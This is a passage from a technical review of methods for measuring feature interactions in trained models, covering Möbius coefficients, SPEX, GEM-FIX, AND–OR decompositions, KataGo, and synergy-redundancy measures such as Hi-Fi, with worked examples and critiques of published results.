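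A second study looked at attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as it answered multiple-choice questions about US history. The researchers removed a head by setting its output to zero. They studied three groups of three layers, with 96 heads in each group, and made 5,000 queries per group, which took about two and a half hours. They fit the surrogates to the model's accuracy on 120 questions, used the surrogates to choose which heads to keep, and tested the reduced models on the other 111 questions.

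The models reduced with ProxySPEX were more accurate than those reduced with a linear fit or by taking the best of 5,000 random choices. In a later overview, Butler and colleagues report that a model with heads removed in this way can outperform the full model. Such gains are uncertain with only 111 test questions, since an accuracy of 70% would have a standard error of about four percentage points.

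The heads in the first three layers had mostly additive effects. In later layers, interactions, mainly between heads in the same layer, accounted for more of the variance.

#### Interactions without a lower-order trace

Each step in growing a decision tree adds the split that most improves the prediction at that step, regardless of what later splits could add. This greedy method fails for the parity function of three features. As shown earlier, the function's average does not change until all three features are known, so the first two splits do not improve the prediction and the method has no basis for selecting them.

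The function $g = (x_1 - x_2)(x_3 - x_4)(x_5 - x_6)$ from an earlier section has the same problem. It is a sum of eight three-way parity functions with coefficients of ±1/8, and it has no lower-order terms. On such functions, random fluctuations in the sample determine a tree's first splits. To find a five-way parity function among 100 features, a tree would have to pick four of the five features by chance in the first four splits on a path. If every feature is equally likely to be picked, the probability is about one in 800,000.

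Butler and colleagues confirmed this weakness in simulations, where the trees performed poorly on functions made of ten random five-way parity functions. When the researchers added coefficients for every subset of those ten sets of five features, boosted trees did far better than linear fits, random forests and neural networks. SPEX can find an isolated parity function because it identifies the whole set of features from the pattern of signs.

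Changing the masks helps in some cases. If each feature is kept with probability 3/4 instead of 1/2, the average of a three-way parity function becomes +1/4 or −1/4 depending on feature 1, which gives the trees a signal. But this doesn't work for $g$, because $x_3 - x_4$ still averages zero.

### Fitting all the Möbius coefficients at once

A different approach includes all $2^n$ Möbius coefficients in one regression without listing them. Mohammadi, Tiddi and Ten Teije (2025), in *Unlocking the Game*, present a polynomial-time algorithm for this called GEM-FIX. Infinitely many sets of coefficients can match a limited number of outputs, so the method prefers those with the smallest sum of squares. The solution then has a simple form, with one weight $\alpha_T$ for each queried coalition $T$:

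$$m(S) = \sum_{T \supseteq S} \alpha_T.$$

The algorithm finds the weights by solving a system of linear equations. The matrix entry for two coalitions $T$ and $U$ is $2^{|T \cap U|} - 1$, the number of non-empty sets contained in both, with a small constant added on the diagonal to allow for errors. Solving the system takes time proportional to the cube of the number of queries, regardless of the number of coefficients.

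A two-feature example shows the effect of preferring small coefficients. Suppose $v(\varnothing) = v(1) = 0$ and $v(12) = 1$, and nobody has queried feature 2 alone. The output could come entirely from feature 2 or entirely from the pair. Ignoring the constant on the diagonal, the weights are $\alpha_1 = -1/2$ and $\alpha_{12} = 1/2$, which gives $m(2) = m(12) = 1/2$. The algorithm splits the effect evenly because this minimizes the sum of squares, even if the true effect comes entirely from feature 2 or entirely from the pair. Its speed is therefore consistent with the lower bound on queries from the previous section, since it finds one of many possible answers, not necessarily the true one.

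#### What the regression needs to see

A single AND of four features can have exactly the right coefficients only if the queries include all 15 of its non-empty subsets. Each weight adds the same amount to every subset of its coalition, so the weights on smaller coalitions must cancel the lower-order terms. If some of those coalitions are missing, part of the effect spreads to other sets of features.

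Mohammadi and colleagues tested the method on 120 simulated functions, each with two interactions of order two, two of order three and two of order four.

| Order | True interactions | Found | False detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 240 | 236 | 43 |
| 3 | 240 | 228 | 32 |
| 4 | 240 | 160 | 19 |

The method missed a third of the four-way interactions. False detections were more common when true interactions overlapped. For example, when interactions 12 and 123 were present, it also reported 13 and 23.

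Scaling to hundreds of features brings further problems. Two random coalitions of 50 out of 100 features share about 25, so their entry in the system is about $2^{25}$, compared with $2^{50}$ on the diagonal. The algorithm therefore treats their outputs as almost unrelated and predicts nearly zero for a new random coalition. Mohammadi and colleagues use Kernel SHAP's sampling scheme, which favours very small and very large coalitions. Such coalitions overlap more usefully, but the outputs of the large ones are still spread over an enormous number of subsets.

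The polynomial running time also covers only the fit. Listing the interactions takes $2^{|T|}$ steps for each coalition with a non-zero weight, or about $10^{15}$ for a coalition of 50. Mohammadi and colleagues suggest adding a penalty that sets many weights to zero, then working through the largest weights until time runs out. But one non-zero weight on a large coalition gives all of that coalition's subsets the same coefficient, so a few non-zero weights can still produce many interactions. The method can miss a highest-order term if the queries include too few of its subsets, or if the time limit cuts the list short.

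### From a candidate to the highest-order term

Each method can return only part of a larger interaction, so its strongest candidates are worth testing directly by comparing their discrete derivatives in different contexts, as described earlier. If the derivative changes between contexts, the candidate belongs to a larger interaction. For a five-feature set, each context takes 32 queries, less than 0.1% of SPEX's budget for 1,000 features.

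Pooled testing can then find the missing members. The search starts with all the other features kept, then masks half of them. If the derivative changes, that half contains at least one missing member; otherwise, the search moves to the other half. Repeated halving finds one missing member among 995 features in about ten rounds, or at most about 640 queries if both halves need testing each time. For the six-way AND that SPEX mistook for six five-way terms, the derivative of any five members is 1 with the sixth kept and 0 with it masked, so this test would find the sixth.

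Like the earlier context checks, this test can fail when coefficients cancel. It also needs a starting candidate, which ProxySPEX may not supply for a function like $g$.

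## What interactions have been measured in trained models?

For most trained models nobody knows the correct list of interactions, which makes the results of a search hard to check. Researchers therefore also test their measures on functions whose interactions they know. Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, used eight features, each uniform between 0 and 1, and eight functions. One function is additive and serves as a control. The other seven contain interactions:

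| Scenario | Function |
|---|---|
| Pair | $x_1 + x_2 + 5x_3x_4$ |
| Suppressor | $2x_1 - 5x_1x_2 + x_3$ |
| Two pairs | $3x_1x_2 - 3x_3x_4 + x_5$ |
| Exclusive-or | exclusive-or of $x_1$ and $x_2$, plus $0.5x_3$ |
| Three-way | $10x_1x_2x_3$ |
| Switch | $4x_1x_2$ if $x_5 > 0.5$, otherwise $x_1$ |
| Correlated | the pair function, with $x_1$ and $x_3$ correlated |

Oh first explained the functions themselves, so any error had to come from the explanation method. Oh then used trained models, which can introduce other errors because a random forest, a boosted-tree model and a small neural network each had to learn the function from 3,000 noisy samples.

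Each measure scores all 28 pairs of features. If a function has $k$ interacting pairs, precision is the share of the $k$ highest scores that belong to those pairs. Oh's measure is the discrete derivative of a pair with all other features kept, averaged over background samples. The table compares it with k-SII, which averages over contexts, and with Friedman's $H^2$, an older statistic that gives each pair one score for the whole model.

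| Model explained | Oh's measure | k-SII | Friedman's $H^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| True function | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Random forest | 0.891 | 0.944 | 1.000 |
| Boosted trees | 0.911 | 0.943 | 0.543 |
| Neural network | 0.856 | 0.948 | 0.152 |

Both local measures are nearly perfect on the true function, where pairs that do not interact score zero. On the trained models, Oh's measure loses more precision than k-SII, mainly on functions with several interactions, where sampling noise can obscure weak real effects. A measure that relies on one context can also miss an interaction. In the switch function, for example, the derivative for $x_1$ and $x_2$ is zero at every input where $x_5$ is 0.5 or less.

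### Why Friedman's H² falls so far

$H^2$ is the share of a pair's joint effect that the two separate effects do not explain. In terms of the functional ANOVA under marginal replacement, it is

$$H^2_{12} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[f_{12}^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(f_1 + f_2 + f_{12})^2\big]}.$$

The trained models had learned the interactions that $H^2$ missed. When Oh averaged the k-SII scores over all inputs, the true pairs ranked first in every scenario, even for the neural network. The likely cause is the denominator of $H^2$. For a product $c\,x_1x_2$ of two independent uniform features, $H^2$ is only 1/7, whatever the value of $c$. A trained model also usually responds slightly to features that the true function ignores. If the separate effects of two such features have a total variance of 0.0001 and their interaction has the same variance, $H^2$ is 1/2, so this meaningless pair outranks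 the real one. k-SII measures interactions in units of the output, so the meaningless pair stays near the bottom of its ranking.

The test covers only pairs, even for the three-way product. A sum of three pair products, $10(x_1x_2 + x_1x_3 + x_2x_3)$, has the same interacting pairs, so high precision on this test is no evidence that a measure can distinguish the two functions. Measures have done less well on higher-order tests with known answers, as Mohammadi and colleagues found in simulations of four-way interactions.

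### When a model lacks an interaction that is in the data

A trained model can also lack an interaction that the data contain, because a simpler rule may already bring the error low enough for training to stop. Li and Zhang (2023) showed this in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* with networks that distinguish birds from background scenery. They coloured every bird blue and every background red, then trained three types of network on the original and the recoloured pictures. In the networks trained on recoloured pictures, sets of several image patches accounted for a smaller share of the total interaction strength. The parts of a bird still appeared together, but colour alone was enough to classify the picture.

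Trained models can also add interactions. Tree ensembles approximate smooth functions with steps, and Oh found that these steps make individual comparisons look like interactions even when the features' effects are additive.

The true interactions in real data are unknown, but measurements can sometimes be compared with what analysts expect. Oh measured interactions in a random forest that predicts medical insurance charges. The strongest pair was smoking and body-mass index, with an average interaction of $3,464, followed by age and number of children with $899. For smokers with an index of 30 or more, the other features raised the effect of smoking by $7,198 on average, though this average comes from only seven people. For smokers with an index below 30, they lowered it by $8,804. The result is plausible because analysts of this data set commonly include an interaction between smoking and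 obesity.

Across six data sets and six types of model, Oh attributes 42% to 79% of the explained effect to interactions. This range is probably too high, because the calculation takes absolute values of the interactions before averaging over background samples. This stops positive and negative interactions from cancelling, while the features' separate effects can still cancel.

### Are only a few coefficients large?

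The largest body of measurements comes from Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The group computes Möbius coefficients, which it calls Harsanyi interactions, for many kinds of networks. Its central claim is that only a few of these coefficients are large for any one input.

Li and Zhang examined networks for tabular data, images and 3D shapes. They called a coefficient large if it exceeded 5% of the largest one, and found 20 to 80 large coefficients per input. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, applied the same threshold to three language models, using 1,000 sentences and treating ten words from each as features. On average, 29 to 51 of the 1,024 coefficients were large. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Primitive Representation Structures for Image Generation*, report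 a similar concentration for OR terms inside four image generators, using nine patches per picture.

*Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* (Zhang, Ren and Lou, 2026) is the newest study and covers image classifiers on 1,000 pictures, language models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on 100 sentences, and a shape classifier on 100 motorbikes. Ten features have about 2,048 candidate interactions, counting both AND and OR terms. On average, between 10 and 79 interactions were large, depending on the model, and model size made little difference.

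A count of this kind leaves out the terms below the threshold, which can have a large combined effect. For example, 974 coefficients that are each just under 5% of the largest could add up to almost 49 times its size. Zhang and colleagues address this by predicting the outputs for all masks from the 100 largest terms, which gives an $R^2$ of 0.997. The small terms therefore matter little for most masks. But leaving out an AND of all ten features would barely lower $R^2$, because that term affects only one of the 1,024 outputs.

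Measuring only ten features also limits what these results show about interaction order. In the image experiments, the patches outside the chosen ten always stay visible. Each measured coefficient is therefore a discrete derivative taken with those patches present, and it includes every larger interaction that combines its own patches with any of them. Zhang and colleagues divide each picture into 25 patches, so an apparent pairwise interaction could be an AND of as many as 17 patches, 15 of which were never masked.

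#### Do the same terms recur?

Any function can be rewritten in terms of Möbius coefficients, so their existence isn't evidence of what a network has learned. Li and Zhang addressed this objection by checking whether the large coefficients recur across inputs, since arbitrary ones should differ from input to input. They found that a list of 30 to 100 sets usually covered 60% to 80% of the large coefficients of inputs in the same category. In the 2026 study, 100 sets covered 83.0% of the large coefficients for faces with glasses and 68.7% for motorbikes.

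Different networks trained for the same task also shared between 50% and 95% of their large terms, with the most overlap among the largest. Randomly chosen sets overlapped by less than 5%, but this baseline is too easy to beat because the random sets match the real ones only in number of terms, not in how many features each term involves. Two networks could overlap more than the random sets just because both have large single-feature terms. Random sets with the same mix of orders would be a fairer baseline.

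### The theorem behind the claim

Ren and colleagues also offer a proof that large coefficients should be few. Let $\bar u(m)$ be the average of $v(S) - v(\varnothing)$ over all coalitions of $m$ features. The theorem has three conditions:

1. For some $M < n$, every set of more than $M$ features has a coefficient of exactly zero.
2. The average output never falls as more features are kept: $\bar u(m') \le \bar u(m)$ whenever $m' \le m$.
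3. The average output does not collapse under masking: for some constant $p > 0$, $\bar u(m') \ge (m'/m)^p \, \bar u(m)$ whenever $m' \le m$.

The theorem cannot serve as evidence that the highest orders are absent, because its first condition assumes that they are. The running example fails this condition, since its full set has a coefficient of 4. In their experiment, Ren and colleagues set $M = 9$ for ten features, which rules out only the full set's coefficient. They support the assumption with measurements in which high-order terms were usually close to zero, and argue that an AND of a hundred features would be an over-fitted pattern that networks do not commonly learn. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) repeats this argument for fine-tuned language models. The expectation is reasonable, but trained models do not always meet it. Bordt and von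 Luxburg's random forest relied on interactions of very high degree.

The proof works with totals. Let $A_k$ be the sum of the coefficients of all sets of size $k$. A random coalition of size $m$ contains a given set of size $k$ with probability

$$q_k = \frac{m(m-1)\cdots(m-k+1)}{n(n-1)\cdots(n-k+1)},$$

so the average output is $\bar u(m) = q_1A_1 + q_2A_2 + \dots + q_mA_m$.

In the running example, the totals are 2, 3 and 4. The formula gives $\bar u(2) = \tfrac{2}{3} \times 2 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times 3 = \tfrac{7}{3}$, the average of the outputs 5, 2 and 0. The conditions restrict these averages, which in turn restricts the totals $A_k$. To get from a total to a number of terms, Ren and colleagues divide by the threshold $\tau$ and by a cancellation factor:

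$$\text{number of large terms of size } k \;\le\; \frac{|A_k|}{\tau \, |\eta_k|}, \qquad \eta_k = \frac{\sum_{|S|=k} m(S)}{\sum_{|S|=k} |m(S)|}.$$

If positive and negative coefficients nearly cancel, $\eta_k$ is close to zero and the bound is useless. The three conditions do not prevent this. Consider a model with ten features:

$$v = x_1 + \dots + x_{10} + c\,(x_1 - x_2)(x_3 - x_4)(x_5 - x_6)(x_7 - x_8)(x_9 - x_{10}).$$

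The product averages to zero over coalitions of any size, so $\bar u(m) = m$, and all three conditions hold with $M = 5$ and $p = 1$. The model still has 32 five-way coefficients of $+c$ or $-c$, and $c$ can be as large as we like. The same construction with forty features has more than a million such terms. Ren and colleagues treat near-cancellation as a separate case with a weaker bound, so limited cancellation is in effect a fourth condition.

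In the language-model experiment, the bounds averaged between 184 and 293 terms, several times the number found. Between 85% and 90% of sentences met the second condition. The remaining sentences also had few large terms, 43 to 80 on average, so sparsity does not seem to depend on that condition.

Zhang and colleagues have since replaced the first and third conditions with a smoothness requirement, which limits how abruptly the average output's growth rate can change as features are added. Their argument no longer assumes that high-order interactions are absent, but it still depends on cancellation, which they measure rather than derive. The cancellation factor averaged 0.376 for language models and 0.247 for image classifiers. Calculating it requires the sum of the absolute sizes of all the terms, so one has to measure the interactions before using the theorem to bound their number.

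### Splitting the output into AND and OR parts

An OR of many features has a large coefficient for every subset, as the spam filter showed, which would spoil the claim that few terms are large. The group therefore writes the output as a sum of two parts:

$$v_{\text{and}}(T) = \tfrac{1}{2} v(T) + \gamma_T, \qquad v_{\text{or}}(T) = \tfrac{1}{2} v(T) - \gamma_T.$$

AND terms come from the first part and OR terms from the second. The numbers $\gamma_T$, one for each coalition, can take any value because they cancel when we add the parts. A computer chooses them to minimise the sum of the absolute values of all the terms. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) applies the same procedure to language models.

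Even this minimum need not be unique. Take the additive model $x_1 + x_2$. It has two single-feature terms of 1, which add up to 2. But it also equals an AND of the two features plus an OR of the two features:

| Features kept | none | 1 | 2 | 1, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 + x_2$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| AND of 1 and 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| OR of 1 and 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

This description also has two terms that add up to 2. No description can have a smaller total, because all the terms are active when every feature is kept, and they must then add up to 2. The procedure can therefore return an order of one or two for the same additive model. The Möbius coefficient of the pair avoids this problem, because the AND contributes +1 and the OR contributes −1, giving the correct value of zero. More generally, any description without negative terms reaches the minimum, so the order of the largest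 AND or OR term is a poor substitute for the order of the highest Möbius term.

The fitting procedure also produces some sparsity by itself. With ten features, it has about twice as many terms as outputs to match, and there is always a minimum where at least about half the terms are zero, even if the outputs are random numbers. Counts of 10 to 79 out of 2,048 are far below half, so the procedure cannot account for all of the sparsity. Applying it to shuffled outputs would show how much it accounts for.

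The fit's tolerance also lets it miss large high-order coefficients. Zhang and colleagues accept any description that matches each output to within 2% of the average difference between the outputs for the full and fully masked inputs. Suppose the outputs contain a ten-way parity pattern of exactly this size. Its ten-way Möbius coefficient is $1{,}024 \times 2\%$, or about 20 times the average difference, but the fit can ignore the pattern. That is sensible if the pattern is noise, but it means that a missing ten-way term is weak evidence that the ten-way coefficient is small.

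Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the split is uncertain. *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* (2024) cites Occam's razor to treat the sparsest description as the most faithful. The group adds that encouraging sparsity does not guarantee it, so the small counts are still an empirical result. They also concede that AND and OR terms are not the only representation, and describe their method as a projection of whatever the network computes. This modest reading fits the evidence better than the claim that the terms are the network's basic units of inference.

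Zhang is the corresponding author of all the studies these counts come from. Butler, Kang and their colleagues provide some outside support, because their methods, SPEX and ProxySPEX, also reproduce much of a language model's output with relatively few terms. However, these methods use parity functions, and their fits are much less exact on long inputs.

### Which orders carry over to new data?

Zhang and colleagues split the training images of a standard data set in half and trained the same type of image classifier on each half. They then checked which large terms of the first classifier also appeared in the second with the same sign. These shared terms accounted for more than 70% of the single-feature effect, but only about a third of the six-way effect. Two pairs of language models also agreed most on terms of one or two words, and terms of eight to ten words were too rare to compare.

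Early in training, the classifier's medium- and high-order terms weakened while its low-order terms grew. Later, as the network began to overfit, the medium- and high-order terms grew again. The network's output may therefore depend on a large high-order term that reflects a peculiarity of the training data.

An earlier result from the group is harder to reconcile with the idea that high-order interactions are unimportant. *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2021) measured interactions between pairs of image patches while varying the number of other patches present. The interactions were strong when fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the other patches were present, and weak when about half were. If a model has no interactions above order $M$, a pair's average derivative is a polynomial of degree at most $M-2$ in the number of other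 features present. A curve that stays low and then rises steeply when nearly all the others are present would need a high degree, and therefore high-order interactions.

Part of this shape may come from averaging the derivatives before taking the absolute value. Positive and negative derivatives can cancel in the middle, but not at either end, where there is only one context. Averaging the absolute values instead would show whether the dip in the middle is real.

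### A network that plays Go

Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game*, applied the AND–OR method to KataGo, a program that has beaten top human players. They hoped to find patterns of stones that could teach people something new. They explained KataGo's estimate of who will win, expressed as the log-odds of a win for White. On each board they chose five white and five black stones as features and left the other stones in place.

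Between 80% and 85% of the interactions were negligible. The threshold for a large interaction was 15% of the largest one, three times as high as in the studies of other networks. Most of the large interactions were also of high order, which made them hard to interpret and unlikely to recur in other games. In one illustration, three patterns of three stones reappeared on another board, but a pattern of eight stones did not.

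Zhou and colleagues attribute the high-order interactions to masking. In real games the two players have similar numbers of stones, but removing stones at random can leave one side far ahead. The log-odds then level off, so each further white stone adds less when White already has many. This is an interaction among all the stones that contribute to the lead, and it can produce terms of every order.

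Their remedy is to subtract from the output a correction that depends only on the difference between the numbers of white and black stones. After this change, more than 90% of the interactions on 50 boards were small, and the high-order ones were much weaker. But the procedure fitted the corrections to minimise the total size of the interactions, and it also allowed each output to shift by up to 0.38. An optional setting further penalised the 386 sets of six or more stones. The final interactions therefore describe an adjusted score, and their low order is partly a result of the adjustment.

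Each board still had 100 to 250 large terms. To simplify them, Zhou and colleagues looked for groups of stones that appear together in many terms, and gave each group a share of every term that contains it. Professional players helped choose 50 groups to score, then interpreted some of the results. On one board, adding a certain white stone to a group reduced White's advantage, and the players agreed that it was a low-value move. On another, one group of three stones scored +1.00 for White, while a group that shared two of those stones scored −1.15, and the players could not explain why.

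These players also co-wrote the paper, and they saw the scores before interpreting them. People can often find a reason for a score after seeing it. Asking other professionals to predict the sign of each score in advance would be a stronger test.

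## Can one number tell synergy from redundancy?

The Go players had to explain why some groups of stones had positive scores and others negative ones. For pairs, a positive interaction is usually interpreted as synergy and a negative one as redundancy, or overlap.

Even for pairs, this reading only works if a larger output means a larger benefit. Suppose two words each lower a sentiment score by 1, and together they also lower it by only 1. The words are completely redundant, but their interaction is −1 + 1 + 1 = +1. Explaining the reduction in the model's error instead of its output avoids this problem, but another problem appears with three features.

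| The output is 1 if the input has | Each pair's coefficient | Triple's coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| either of two features | −1 | none |
| any of three features | −1 | +1 |
| all of three features | 0 | +1 |

The triple's coefficient is +1 both in the second row, where the features are redundant because any one is enough, and in the third row, where all three are needed. In the second row, the interaction between features 1 and 2 is −1 when feature 3 is absent, because they overlap fully, and 0 when it is present, because neither adds anything. The third-order coefficient is the change from −1 to 0, which is +1. Reversing the sign for sets of three would not help, because the third row would then look redundant.

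### Three numbers for each feature

Another approach measures how much a feature's contribution varies between contexts. *Assessing high-order effects in feature importance via predictability decomposition* (Ontivero-Ortega, Faes and colleagues, 2024) introduced one such method, Hi-Fi, which fits regressions on different sets of features and measures how much adding one feature reduces the error. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) adapted it to a model that is already trained. This version, Stochastic Hi-Fi, masks features instead of refitting the model.

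Let $L(T)$ be the model's average loss when it keeps only the features in $T$ and draws the rest from a background distribution. The gain from feature $i$ in context $T$ is $g_i(T) = L(T) - L(T \cup i)$. Aghilar and colleagues define

$$U_i = \min_T g_i(T), \qquad R_i = g_i(\varnothing) - U_i, \qquad S_i = \max_T g_i(T) - g_i(\varnothing).$$

The unique value $U_i$ is the least the feature adds in any context. The redundant value $R_i$ is how much other features can reduce the feature's standalone gain, and the synergistic value $S_i$ is how much they can increase it. The three values sum to the feature's largest gain.

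These definitions separate the two rules that have the same third-order coefficient. If any one of the three features is enough, each has $U = 0$, $R = 1$ and $S = 0$. If all three are necessary, each has $U = 0$, $R = 0$ and $S = 1$. In the running example, if $v$ is the reduction in loss, adding feature 1 increases $v$ by 2, 5, 2 or 9 depending on the context, so feature 1 has $U = 2$, $R = 0$ and $S = 7$.

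With only two features, however, the method gives no more information than a signed score. Each feature has two gains, one when it is added alone and one when it is added after the other feature. If the second gain is smaller, the difference counts as redundancy, and if it is larger, as synergy. $S_i - R_i$ is therefore the ordinary pair interaction, and at least one of $S_i$ and $R_i$ is zero.

*Between Hi-Fi and MMI* (Van Santen, Rosseel and Marinazzo, 2026) proves the equivalent result for a version of Hi-Fi that measures information in bits. In one of its examples, redundancy and synergy cancel. The target consists of two bits. Both sources contain the first bit, and the second is the exclusive-or of two further bits, one from each source. Each source's gain is one bit, whether it is used alone or added to the other, so Hi-Fi is zero for both redundancy and synergy, although there is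 one bit of each. With three or more features, $R_i$ and $S_i$ can both be positive because the smallest and largest gains can come from different contexts.

Other measures do detect both in this example, but they give different results in others. For the AND of two random bits, Van Santen and colleagues report redundancies from 0 to 0.31 bits, depending on the measure. All the measures give the same value for redundancy minus synergy, a single signed number. Separating the two requires a further assumption about what it means for two sources to carry the same information.

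### The three-way XOR theorem

Aghilar and colleagues argue that signed pair scores cannot represent all three kinds of value. Their theorem concerns a model that computes the exclusive-or (parity) of three random bits, with a uniform background. They claim that STII and Faith-Shap give every pair a score of zero, which erases the interaction. They say SII gives every pair +1/4 or −1/4, which makes a three-way effect look like a pairwise one. Their method gives each feature $U = 0$, $R = 0$ and $S = 1/2$.

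The calculation is short enough to check by hand. If any bit is missing, the prediction is wrong half the time, so the expected squared loss is 1/2. With all three bits, the loss is 0. The reduction in loss is therefore zero for every coalition except the full one, and the only non-zero Möbius coefficient is $m(123) = 1/2$. The scores then depend on the explanation order:

| Index | Each pair, order 2 | Each pair, order 3 | Triple, order 3 |
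|---|---|---|---|
| SII | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| k-SII | 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Faith-Shap | 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 |
| STII | 1/6 | 0 | 1/2 |

No index gives the pairs zero at order 2. The proof specifies an order of at least three for k-SII, and its assumption that STII and Faith-Shap pair scores do not depend on higher-order coefficients also holds here only from order 3. But at order 3 the same indices give the triple its full 1/2, so the interaction disappears only if someone computes an order-3 explanation and discards the triple's score.

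The theorem therefore shows that pair scores describe a three-way effect poorly, which is a case of the truncation problem discussed earlier. It does not show that scalar scores cannot represent the effect. Aghilar and colleagues say that the result is not a universal impossibility, but they write in their abstract that signed pair scores fundamentally conflate the three kinds of value.

The theorem also compares scores from two different games. The ±1/4 comes from explaining the model's output, where the triple's coefficient is +1/2 or −1/2 depending on the input. The values of $U$, $R$ and $S$ come from explaining the loss, where the coefficient is always +1/2. Part of the contrast is due to this switch from output to loss, which could be made with any index.

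### What the three numbers leave out

A full set of Möbius coefficients loses nothing, so it also determines $U$, $R$ and $S$. The reverse is not true, as these two games show:

| Number of features kept | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Triple's coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss reduction, first game | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | +1/2 |
| Loss reduction, second game | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 | −1/2 |

The first is the parity game, where nothing helps until all three features are present. In the second, two features are already useful. Yet every feature in both games has $U = 0$, $R = 0$ and $S = 1/2$. Aghilar and colleagues also define synergy and redundancy for pairs, as the largest positive and negative discrete derivatives over all contexts. Every pair in both games has synergy 1/2 and redundancy 0. Their scores therefore do not distinguish effects that need two features from effects that need three.

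The better argument for their method is that people need summaries. Ten features have 1,024 coefficients but only 30 values of $U$, $R$ and $S$. Extremes can also show interactions that cancel out in averages. For majority voting among three features, SII gives each pair zero, but the pair-level scores are 1 for synergy and 1 for redundancy.

However, explaining the loss can introduce interactions that the model doesn't have, because the error is squared. Suppose a model computes $x_1 + x_2$, the baseline is (0, 0) and the target is the model's own prediction for the full input. At the input (1, 1), the loss is 4 with neither feature kept, 1 with only one and 0 with both. Adding a feature lowers the loss by 3 if it is added first and by 1 if it is added second, so $U = 1$, $R = 2$ and $S = 0$. At (1, −1), the loss is 0 with neither feature, 1 with only one and 0 with both, so $U = -1$, $R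 = 0$ and $S = 2$. The same additive model therefore looks redundant at (1, 1) and synergistic at (1, −1).

### Tests with known answers

Aghilar and colleagues trained small neural networks on the parity function with an irrelevant fourth feature. They divided the magnitude of their own scores by that of the pair scores from other indices, and reported ratios of 411 for SII and 412 for Faith-Shap. By the theorem, the ratio for SII should be only 2, since their pair synergy is 1/2 and SII is 1/4 in magnitude. They may have averaged the SII scores over inputs before taking absolute values, in which case +1/4 and −1/4 would cancel. The two ratios are also nearly identical, which fits the order-2 calculation, where SII and Faith-Shap agree, better than the theorem, which puts them in opposite groups.

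A second test used eight features with known roles: a redundant pair, a synergistic pair, one unique feature and a synergistic triple. The estimates' correlation with the true roles was 0.98 for unique value and 0.91 for pair synergy, but only 0.19 for single-feature redundancy and 0.26 for pair redundancy. The method therefore largely failed to recover redundancy, one of the three quantities it is meant to separate.

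This failure may come from the test. If two features carry the same information, a network may learn to use only one of them, and masking then shows no redundancy in the network. Refitting on different features, as the original Hi-Fi does, would reveal the redundancy in the data. Synergy in the original Hi-Fi, however, can appear without any interaction in the fitted function. Ontivero-Ortega and colleagues describe two correlated features that count as synergistic even though the target depends on them linearly.

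### Adding features in random order

*A General Algorithm for Detecting Higher-Order Interactions via Random Sequential Additions* (Shamail and McWhite, 2025) puts synergy and redundancy on one scale. Its method adds features to a model in many random orders and records how much each one reduces the mean squared error. For a pair of features A and B, each order gives a point, with A's contribution on the horizontal axis and B's on the vertical. Orders in which A comes before B form one cloud of points, and the rest form another. If the features are redundant, only the one added first contributes, so the first cloud lies along the horizontal axis and the second along the vertical. If they are synergistic, only the one added later contributes, and the clouds swap axes.

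The L-score summarises this pattern as

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2} \, s_1 s_2 \, (h_1 - h_2),$$

where $s$ measures how elongated a cloud is and $h$ runs from −1 for a vertical cloud to 1 for a horizontal one. Redundancy gives +1 and synergy gives −1, the reverse of the usual signs. In a test where one feature was a noisy transformation of another, the L-score detected the redundancy but SHAP interaction values did not. This is the same difference between redundancy in the data and redundancy in a model.

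Shamail and McWhite also claim that pair scores reveal higher-order interactions. For the product $x_1x_2x_3$, all three pairs score about −0.7, and the error falls only when the third feature is added. But pair scores alone are ambiguous, because a function with no three-way term, such as $x_1x_2 + x_1x_3 + x_2x_3$, can score similarly. If the features are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the first feature added reduces this function's error by 0, the second by 1 and the third by 2. Fitting each cloud's direction from the origin then gives every pair an L-score of about −0.8, close to the score for the three-way product. Fitting it from the cloud's centre gives 0, which would normally mean independence. The gains do distinguish the two functions, since they are 0, 1 and 2 for the sum and 0, 0 and 1 for the product, but reducing them to one score per pair loses this information.

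### Chest X-rays

Aghilar and colleagues also applied Stochastic Hi-Fi to a network that detects disease in chest X-rays. They used 880 images with boxes marking the abnormality and divided each image into 196 patches. They measured how often a method's highest-scoring point fell inside the box. They also used deletion, which removes patches starting with the highest-scoring and averages the network's score as they are removed, so lower is better.

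| Method | Point inside the box | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic Hi-Fi | 28.6% | 0.269 |
| GradCAM | 26.8% | 0.332 |
| Plain gradient | 43.3% | 0.315 |
| Integrated Gradients | 33.5% | 0.294 |
| Random scores | 3.0% | 0.309 |

The paper emphasises that Stochastic Hi-Fi improves on the deletion score of GradCAM, a widely used method for highlighting image regions. GradCAM is a weak baseline here, since random scores also beat it. Stochastic Hi-Fi still has the best deletion score, but the plain gradient finds the marked region much more often. Neither measure tests whether Stochastic Hi-Fi separates synergy from redundancy correctly.

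The smallest and largest gains are also hard to estimate with so many patches. The method took 1,000 sampling steps per image, out of $2^{196}$ possible coalitions, so it probably missed the true extremes. Noise, by contrast, exaggerates them. With ten features, each feature has 512 contexts. If its gains have independent errors with standard deviation $\sigma$, a feature with no effect will typically show about $3\sigma$ each of redundancy and synergy.

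### Attention heads in GPT-2

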